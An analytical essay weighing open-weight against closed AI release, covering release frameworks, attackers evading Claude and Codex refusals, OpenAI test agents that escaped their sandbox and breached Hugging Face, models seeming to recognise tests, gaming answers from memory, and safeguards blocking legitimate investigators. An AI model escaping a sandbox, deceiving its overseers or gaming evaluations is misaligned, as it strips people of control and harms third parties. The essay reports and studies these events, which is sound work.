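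Trials are slow as well. The results of this one appeared six months after it ended, and by then developers had released newer models. Delaying a release by two weeks, as Z.ai did, doesn't leave time for an eight-week trial.

### A framework for deciding

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues proposed a way to turn test results into release decisions. They ask developers to consider four dimensions together.

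| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are open |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what controls | People can run it anywhere, and the developer can't monitor them |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | One release reaches everyone from ordinary users to well-funded attackers |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a particular harm possible | Developers have to consider what an attacker could train the model to do |
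| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders can use and adapt the model too |

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together outpace the fourth. The framework then sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

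Tse and colleagues argue that the thresholds should be stricter for open-weight models, because the developer has no filters or monitoring to reduce the risk after release. A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and share the altered copy, so ordinary users don't need the skill to do it. An ability that is acceptable in a closed model could therefore be too dangerous in an open one.

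This reasoning is sound, but the framework doesn't quantify how much stricter the thresholds should be. It calls for a "holistic judgment" and states that different people may reach different conclusions about the same model. The resilience dimension is especially hard to apply because whether a model is acceptable in a society can depend on how prepared that society is, but people everywhere can download the weights. A developer would have to consider the least prepared countries as well as its own.

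The framework also recommends lighter testing for open models that are well below the most capable closed models. This again ties the standard to a baseline that moves as closed models improve, although the framework's fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes should identify some dangerous models.

Tse and colleagues omit loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control, from their list of risks because they say there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. The record so far partly supports them. In September 2026 Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese AI deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. But The Straits Times notes that there was no evidence that these agents escaped their operators' control,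 unlike the rogue agents at US companies.

That is a weak reason to leave the risk out altogether, because such incidents could easily go unnoticed on private copies. Tse and colleagues call for extra caution about misuse because the developer can't see or control how the model is used, and the same reasoning applies to loss of control.

### From possible harm to actual harm

Tests can settle some cases. If well-equipped testers can't get a model to do something dangerous even after altering it, most attackers probably can't either, at least until better tools appear. The gpt-oss study came close to this result for cybersecurity.

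A test that finds a dangerous ability is less conclusive, because it shows only that harm is possible. In Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took the model eight hours, needed 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40. Such an attack is evidently cheap, but the test can't show how many people will try one, how many would have succeeded with another model, or how many of their targets will have fixed the flaws.

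Test scores can also mislead in both directions. In separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, and so reached correct answers without solving the problems, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Tse and colleagues point out that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could make them look safer than they are.

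These tests also don't measure the benefits of a release. ExploitBench gives a model the same score whether the person using it wants to attack a browser or repair it, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. To find out who is right, researchers would have to give the same model to a hospital's security staff and to people acting as the gang, and see which side gained more.

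## Whether closed safeguards stop misuse or move it elsewhere

The benefit of closed control depends on how well closed models' safeguards work in ordinary use.

A safeguard can err by letting a malicious request through or by blocking a legitimate one, and reducing one error usually increases the other. When malicious requests are rare, even a good safeguard can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 cybersecurity requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. If its safeguard stops 90 per cent of the malicious requests and 5 per cent of the others, it blocks 900 malicious requests and 4,950 legitimate ones, so about 85 per cent of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

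Even a correct refusal prevents harm only if the person doesn't get equally good help elsewhere.

### One attacker and 14 companies

In June 2026 the security research group OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, an unusually complete record of one man's attacks. He had broken into a server and was using it to run Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents that write and run code. The server's owner copied his files and gave them to OALABS. The report describes break-ins at 14 or more companies and more than 1,000 sessions.

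Across all those sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex one. The attacker got past most of these refusals, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). He often gave only vague instructions, and Claude supplied much of the expertise he seemed to lack. Most of the refusals came after the break-ins, when he wanted to make money from the stolen data. The logs don't show whether he succeeded.

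Ten flags in 1,000 sessions doesn't mean the safeguards miss 99 per cent of attacks, because a session can contain many requests, and some of this man's requests were harmless, such as one for help with his CV. The logs also come from an attacker who kept going. Someone who gave up after a refusal would have left no victims and probably no logs for researchers to find. The models he used were at least a generation old. But the safeguards clearly failed in this case, and monitoring was difficult because he was using a copy of Claude Code stolen from a software developer.

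Claude's safeguards also hindered legitimate work, repeatedly interrupting the OALABS researchers while they were building a tool to analyse the attacker's logs. One of the researchers argues against stricter refusals, partly because he thinks the same attacks would probably work with less restrictive models such as Kimi, though nobody has tested this.

Researchers at the networking company Cisco found a similar pattern in a larger collection of logs, which attackers had accidentally exposed online. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that most attackers got models to comply without sophisticated techniques. One model refused to keep working on a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after it had written a working version. Skilled attackers gained far more from AI than novices did.

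Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers whose logs Cisco's researchers studied mostly used closed models. This doesn't establish that most AI-assisted hacking depends on closed models, because the researchers relied on logs that cloud-based tools leave behind and would probably miss many people who run open models privately.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

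Supporters of open weights often cite the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

OpenAI explains in its technical report that it was testing two models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but they could get software packages through an internal service called Artifactory.

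There had been warnings since May, when agents in other training runs began using Artifactory as a shared message board and some exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had already gained administrator access to Artifactory, and they used it so heavily that it became unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI took the affected system offline, blocked the vulnerable routes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the message board was.

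The next day agents began reaching the internet again, and they then exploited another unknown flaw in Artifactory. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. An independent investigation by METR (2026) found that 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The next day agents uploaded datasets designed to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers and run commands on them. The agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines within 13 hours of first running code on one of the company's systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

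Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to help sort security alerts. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible or which model the attacker had used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. While investigating a 19 July alert about other activity inside OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account where the agents had been storing files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that it had found the same account and an OpenAI server name in its investigation. OpenAI announced its responsibility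 on 21 July, ten days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

### How closed models blocked the investigation

Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agents had done. It first tried leading closed models through their developers' APIs. The material included real attack commands, and the safeguards blocked it because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

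Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This open-weight model had trailed the best closed ones in tests of hacking ability. It helped investigators reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. The attacker's data and the stolen credentials also stayed inside the company.

This is good evidence that closed safeguards can block a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that a weaker open model can be good enough to use instead. But one incident can't show how often this happens, or whether defenders gain more from GLM-5.2 than attackers do. Hugging Face also has more expertise and hardware for running large models than most victims of an attack. A closed developer could have solved the immediate problem by vetting Hugging Face's security team beforehand and relaxing the safeguards for it, though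 the data would still have left Hugging Face.

Hugging Face says the case is not an argument against safeguards on closed services. It advises defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and vetting a capable model they can run themselves. Z.ai has promoted its next model, GLM-5.3, as a tool for defenders, and offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. Axios reports that Z.ai also acknowledges it can't control how people use the published weights.

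The attacking models in this incident were closed, so keeping weights private was not enough to prevent harm. But the incident is weak evidence about the safeguards that ordinary users encounter, because these agents ran without them. OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack. Outsiders could check this by running those safeguards on the agents' logs.

A developer that planned to publish its model's weights could have had the same accident, since it would also test the model privately first. The intrusion is therefore stronger evidence about the dangers of internal testing than about either kind of release. OpenAI's control of the research model did help afterwards, when it stopped all use of the model and locked away the weights.

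### What banned users did next

Closed developers can cite the accounts they have banned, such as those of the state-backed hackers OpenAI described to NTIA. A ban's effect on misuse depends on what the banned users do next, and Anthropic has published some evidence on this.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from Russian espionage to fake dating apps. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, Anthropic found none of this misuse on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Their stronger safeguards may have prevented it, but Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, and the public can't use Mythos at all.

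Five of the cases involved biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and countries, and doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer had already built a way to redirect requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them.

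Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that had hidden the users' locations, and warned other AI companies and the authorities. The operator was back within days and then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results. So the filter stopped the original request, but the sensitive work could move to other models.

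In another case, a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimates provided mainly clerical help. If that is right, the filters reduced the help the researcher received without stopping the research.

In the other three cases, the filters let most or all of the work through. For example, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic had designed its filters mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, and this research could equally have led to new medicines. The company concludes that filters can't reliably detect a scientist's intentions, and that it should offer its models' strongest biological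 abilities only to trusted users.

Some bans come after the user has already got what they needed. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform runs on locally installed models, so the ban ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not stop the surveillance. Before they were banned, weapons engineers in Yemen had also built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

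Other attackers use stolen API keys, so they have no account of their own to lose. One hacktivist spent a month attacking European political organisations this way and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Disabling a stolen key also cuts off its owner, and the thief may have more keys.

These cases show that people can return or switch models after a ban, but not how many do. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it can follow former users only if they come back or another company shares information about them. It can't distinguish someone who gives up from someone who moves to an open model and never returns. Reporting how many banned users it detects again would improve the evidence, but would still miss those who had moved elsewhere.

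### Why Chinese hackers choose DeepSeek

Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers* (Uren, 2025) predicted that the company's models would give Chinese cyber spies their own AI capability. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 has since obtained scripts and logs in which hackers affiliated with the Chinese government use DeepSeek throughout their operations. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI. Other causes may have contributed to the increase, and researchers couldn't always identify which model the hackers used.

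TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, says these hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has few safeguards against hacking. They also want Western models, but getting past their safeguards takes much more effort. The researchers had seen no attacks using the stronger Kimi K3, which they think is too expensive for hackers to run.

Closed safeguards don't entirely stop these groups from using the models. The security firm TeamT5 found that one group used Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. CyCraft, another security firm, found that a seller of hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

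Supporters of closed control can argue that safeguards are working if they push experienced hackers towards less capable models, and that a powerful model with few safeguards has given those hackers an alternative. Supporters of open weights can reply that the hackers are still attacking, and more often than before. They can also argue that restricting American open models would not stop hackers from using DeepSeek, and that another open model of similar ability would add little risk.

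Both arguments fit TeamT5's evidence. To choose between them, researchers would need to know how much less harm people do after switching. Suppose a safeguard stops a share *c* of harmful users, a share *d* of those people switch to another model, and each then does a fraction *q* of the harm they would have done with the first. The share of harm prevented is

*c* × (1 − *d* × *q*)

If a safeguard stops half of the harmful users, but 70 per cent of those users switch to an equally useful substitute, it prevents 15 per cent of the harm. If the substitute lets them do only 60 per cent as much harm, the safeguard prevents 29 per cent. Safeguards can be worth having even when most people switch, but their benefit shrinks as the alternatives improve.

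TeamT5's evidence suggests that *d* is high for Chinese state hackers, but nobody has measured *q*. For one attacker in Cisco Talos' collection, *q* was probably close to 1. When one model refused to help him find weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram, he switched to an uncensored one that did the work quickly. In at least one case, the resulting agent copied an app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users. A weaker substitute might be much less useful for a harder task.

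Weak safeguards and open weights are separate reasons for hackers to choose DeepSeek, since stricter filters on the company's own service wouldn't affect those who run their own copies.

### Sexual abuse imagery

Synthetic images of child sexual abuse are the best-documented harm from open-weight models. Modified open models are the most common tools for making these images, and the problem is growing quickly.

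The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material and works to remove it, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of them were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026 and 4,512 in the whole of 2025, so the monthly rate almost tripled.

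British children are also reporting more faked or manipulated sexual images of themselves. Analysts confirmed more of these images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026).

These figures include only what analysts found or children reported. They also don't separate images made with open models from those made with closed ones, so they can't show how much of the increase came from open models.

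Open models are hard to control here because offenders share small add-on files that adapt an image model, including files trained to depict particular children. In December 2025 IWF analysts found 202 adapted models on one dark web forum, some of which depicted known abuse victims. The files are hard to remove because they are easy to share and can run offline.

Closed tools have also done serious harm. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let users generate sexually explicit images of women and minors, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026). In December 2025 the detection company Copyleaks estimated that Grok was producing about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute. That estimate includes images of adults, so it can't be compared directly with the IWF's counts.

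After a public outcry, Musk's social network X said it would stop Grok from editing images of people in revealing clothes and would block users from generating similar images of real people in countries where such images are illegal. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, welcomed the restrictions but continued to investigate what had gone wrong, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create 'frightening' number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026).

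Grok was dangerous partly because it was so easy to use. Its developer's control over the service did little good until the company used it, but the company could then change the service for everyone. Some people whom Grok turned away may have switched to open models or other apps. The restrictions probably prevented more abuse by casual users than by committed offenders, who seem more likely to take the trouble to switch, but nobody has measured how many people did.

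## Whether withholding a model gives defenders a head start

Besides blocking individual requests, a developer worried about misuse can keep a new model from the public for some months and give early access to people who repair software, so that they can fix flaws before attackers have a model that finds them. Supporters of closed control say this gives defenders a head start.

The delay is worthwhile if

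*r* × *H* > *C*

where *H* is the harm attackers would do if everyone got the model on the same day, *r* is the share of that harm that defenders prevent by starting early, and *C* is the cost of making everyone else wait. Suppose attackers would do $10 billion of damage and early repairs prevent 10 per cent of it. The delay then saves $1 billion, so it is worthwhile if waiting costs less than that. Some of the people waiting are defenders too, and Hugging Face's trouble getting help from closed models during its July break-in suggests that they can lose a good deal.

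The value of *r* depends on how soon other people get an equally capable model and how much defenders repair by then. It measures damage rather than the number of flaws, because one flaw in a popular web server can allow more damage than a thousand in programs few people run. If attackers already had the same ability, *r* is close to zero however much defenders repair.

### GPT-2's nine months

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing text. In February it published a small version with 124 million weights and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use the full version to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It released two intermediate versions in May and August, and the full version in November. OpenAI then reported that it had seen no strong evidence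 of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda.

Defenders had little to repair in those nine months. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. In August, OpenAI lost control of the delay when two computer science graduates published their own model of the same size, built with an estimated $50,000 of computing time. The lack of misuse probably means that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, rather than that the delay worked, because the graduates' copy caused no obvious harm either.

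### How long the lag lasts

The most direct measurement of the capability lag in cybersecurity is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AISI published in July 2026. AISI gave open and closed models the same 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually do 18 of the tasks, while eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older.

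AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model with the hacking skill can also stall because it can't keep a long job going. Together, the results suggest a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had suggested 6 to 10 months.

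The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts help if success is partly luck, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

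AISI did little to elicit the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The evidence that the lag is shrinking is also weak, because it comes from only two open models.

The US government's estimate of the lag was longer for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the best closed ones, but it measured overall ability rather than cybersecurity alone. CAISI later found that the two lags differed for GLM-5.2, whose overall ability was similar to that of a closed model from December 2025 and whose cyber ability was similar to that of one from February 2026.

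| Open model | What the testers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated networks (AISI) | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability (CAISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks (AISI) | Almost 7 months |

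These estimates go out of date quickly. By late July, Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests. AISI also warned that its figures could not be used to predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, closed models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest gains in cyber ability AISI had recorded.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to selected partners. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios. It released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. In Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built almost as many working exploits as Mythos Preview, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Fasano and colleagues accept that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 therefore lagged Mythos Preview by less than five months, at least for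 the kind of attack in that test.

The head start can be shorter than the lag, because attackers don't have to wait for open weights if they can misuse another closed model. In May, TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* described an academic paper in which public models such as GPT-5.5 rediscovered some of the flaws linked to Mythos Preview. The paper suggests that part of the head start was gone within two months, but it doesn't show that attackers could have found the same flaws unaided, because the researchers worked under controlled conditions.

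In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open models had made the debate about restricting Mythos Preview irrelevant. The restriction was never going to last long, but a temporary delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it well.

### What defenders repaired

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it thought no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source programs.

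According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported only 22 from two weeks' work with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the new model gave defenders a capability they had lacked.

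Outsiders can follow the open-source work in more detail because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. Claude models first list candidate flaws. Six outside security firms check some of them, and the confirmed ones go to the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Other reports go to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The maintainers then have to write a patch.

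Three snapshots show how the work progressed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the May totals for reports and repairs. The September figures come from the security firm VulnCheck, which has followed the project critically since April, most recently in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
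|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Repaired, by the dashboard's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

The share of flaws repaired depends on the count used. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had heard about, which puts the share at 4.3 per cent of 5,083. By the dashboard's count, maintainers had repaired 629 of 5,087, or 12.4 per cent, twice the share in May.

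*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the larger number includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, while the smaller one includes only ledger entries with the status "fixed". Maintainers had released fixes for 208 flaws since early September, but the ledger status had changed for only 15, a figure VulnCheck emphasized. The ledger therefore seems to be a poor guide to how quickly maintainers fix flaws.

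Maintainers may have repaired more than 12.4 per cent of the real flaws. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, and some were wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. If half of the unchecked reports were wrong, maintainers would have repaired about 18 per cent of the real flaws. The ledger also grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between September and November, so many reports were only a few weeks old.

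However, the repaired share of *reported* flaws matters less for the head start than the repaired share of all the flaws attackers could find. By 8 September, less than two weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, maintainers had repaired 421 flaws, according to Anthropic's count as VulnCheck recorded it at the time. Anthropic's models had by then found 26,153 candidate flaws. If nine in ten of those were real, maintainers had repaired less than 2 per cent of them when attackers got a comparable model; if only half were real, about 3 per cent. Anthropic put the most serious flaws first, so the repairs may have prevented a larger share of the harm.

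A patch protects only those who install it. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*, a Red Hat executive said that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. In May Anthropic said that a patch for a serious flaw took two weeks to write on average. At those speeds, a large company would have installed a patch by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out only if the maintainer had heard about the flaw by early July. The two-week average is optimistic because it leaves out flaws that nobody had yet repaired. Z.ai's early access for security partners shows that an open-weight developer can offer a head start too, but the two weeks it gave them is barely enough time to write a patch.

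### The repairs nobody can count

The partners' private repairs could change this picture substantially, but Anthropic has not published how many there are. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber the 217 in the ledger. If the partners have repaired 60 per cent of the 10,000 serious flaws they had found by May, adding their figures to the open-source ones would raise the overall share repaired from 12 to 44 per cent. If they have repaired only 10 per cent, the overall share would be 11 per cent.

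Partners will probably do better than volunteers because a company can assign staff to its own code and doesn't have to persuade a stranger that the problem is real. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though an "issue" may be much less serious than the flaws Anthropic's partners found.

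But companies can also repair their own code with public models. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched after seven months of Glasswing. Withholding Mythos Preview did not contribute to those repairs, and they suggest that a shortage of people to fix flaws limited progress more than a lack of models to find them.

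Checking flaws carefully before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. Cornelißen runs a small scanning project that has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source programs, after checking each one and preparing evidence that maintainers can reproduce. He says they have repaired 80 per cent of them. He has an interest in promoting his project, and nobody knows whether the method would work for thousands of reports. In May several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overstretched, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

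Another way to judge the project is by the attacks that followed. VulnCheck linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It takes this as a sign that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic had implied. But the count would also be low if patches had arrived in time, or if attackers had exploited other flaws unnoticed. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, but that doesn't make its counts wrong.

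In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic says it expects undisclosed bugs to stay secret for less time because other models increasingly rediscover them. From January 2027, it will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. It will also publish older reports that have passed the 90-day deadline, after a further 30 days' notice.

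A shorter deadline may make maintainers work faster, as immediate publication did with software vendors in Arora's study. But if they can't keep up, Anthropic will reveal unrepaired flaws to attackers. The company says it will supply a patch or a workaround where it can. It hasn't published its rediscovery rate, which would show how much secrecy the new policy gives up. The number of duplicates in its ledger jumped from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, but the rise was so sudden that a change in record-keeping probably explains part of it.

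### What small public models could already do

All this assumes that attackers lacked the ability Anthropic was withholding. Within days of the April announcement, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE questioned this assumption. He gave smaller and cheaper models, most of them open-weight, the code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight models on two security flaws. The first, in the operating system FreeBSD, let an attacker take complete control of a machine over the network. All eight models recognised it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The second, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old and much subtler, because it depended on how the program compared very large numbers. Only OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem.

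Fort gave the models a great deal of help by cutting out the function (the short section of code) that contained the flaw and explaining where its data came from. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the code-scanning company Semgrep made the task harder. It gave five models the whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times for each flaw. Three of the models were closed, including Claude Opus 4.6, and Semgrep classed the other two as open-source. The models named the right function as the main problem and explained part of the flaw in only three of 80 attempts, and they never explained a flaw completely.

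The models did far better when they had only the faulty function to read. All three closed models identified the FreeBSD flaw every time, and one of the other two usually did. Several found part of the OpenBSD flaw, but complete explanations remained rare.

The two results are compatible, because recognising a flaw in ten lines of code is much easier than finding those ten lines in a large program. One reason is false alarms. After a reader challenged him, Fort gave six models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. Only gpt-oss-120b recognised it as safe all three times, and three of the others never did. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them seriously flawed, a model that caught all ten but also flagged half of the sound functions would produce 4,995 false alarms that someone would have to sort through.

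Fort answers that a good system around the model can do the sorting. It can choose which functions to examine, run the code to see whether it crashes, and discard reports that fail the test. Anthropic used this kind of system with Mythos Preview. AISLE's system had found more than 180 vulnerabilities in over 30 projects since mid-2025, and its best results came from other companies' models. That record is better evidence for Fort's view than the test on isolated functions, although AISLE sells the system, so it has an interest in showing that the model matters less.

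A skilled group could therefore have found many serious flaws without Mythos Preview. Anthropic's restriction mainly held back people who couldn't build such a system, and anyone who wanted the model to write the attack as well. Mythos Preview had split its FreeBSD attack across 15 messages to get around a size limit. None of Fort's models produced this solution. Some produced others, but he didn't test whether they worked. The restriction thus delayed the most capable attackers much less than others, so *r* may have been small for state hackers even if it was large for ordinary criminals.

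### What outsiders can check

The security expert Bruce Schneier accepts that Project Glasswing found many flaws, some of them dangerous, but finds it strange that so few had patches by June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he complains that Anthropic withholds the details and "just says 'trust us'". He also rejects the common belief that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Semgrep's tests and Mozilla's results are evidence against him on that point, but they cover only two flaws and one browser, which is too little to settle the question, and the data that could settle it are private.

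Anthropic has a sound reason for withholding details of an unrepaired flaw, since attackers could use them. It has also made some of its claims checkable by publishing a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. The hashes can't prove when Anthropic found a flaw, because the discovery dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the hash.

The checks also cover only part of the work. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of those, or 94 per cent. Anthropic sent them the most serious candidates first, so the rate may not hold for the other 83 per cent. The partners' findings don't appear in the ledger. Publishing the number of flaws each partner had found, repaired and seen its customers patch by late August would let outsiders estimate *r* far better and would help attackers very little.

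### Why biology is different

In software, the person who finds a flaw is often close to knowing how to repair it, and the patch costs almost nothing to copy. Biological defence is much slower. Knowing that someone could make a virus more dangerous doesn't protect anyone. Researchers must develop and test a vaccine or drug, and manufacturers must then produce enough for everyone at risk. Even with heavy government spending on COVID-19, Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines nearly 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most people waited longer for a dose. This asymmetry is why Dario Amodei doubts that broad access favours defenders.

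AISI cautions against applying its estimate of the lag to other abilities. But in SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 was also only a few months behind closed models on biology tasks, so a lag of around six months is a reasonable figure to try. If a defence takes three years to prepare, a six-month delay cuts the time people are exposed from three years to two and a half, but it doesn't let defenders finish first, as a delay sometimes can in software.

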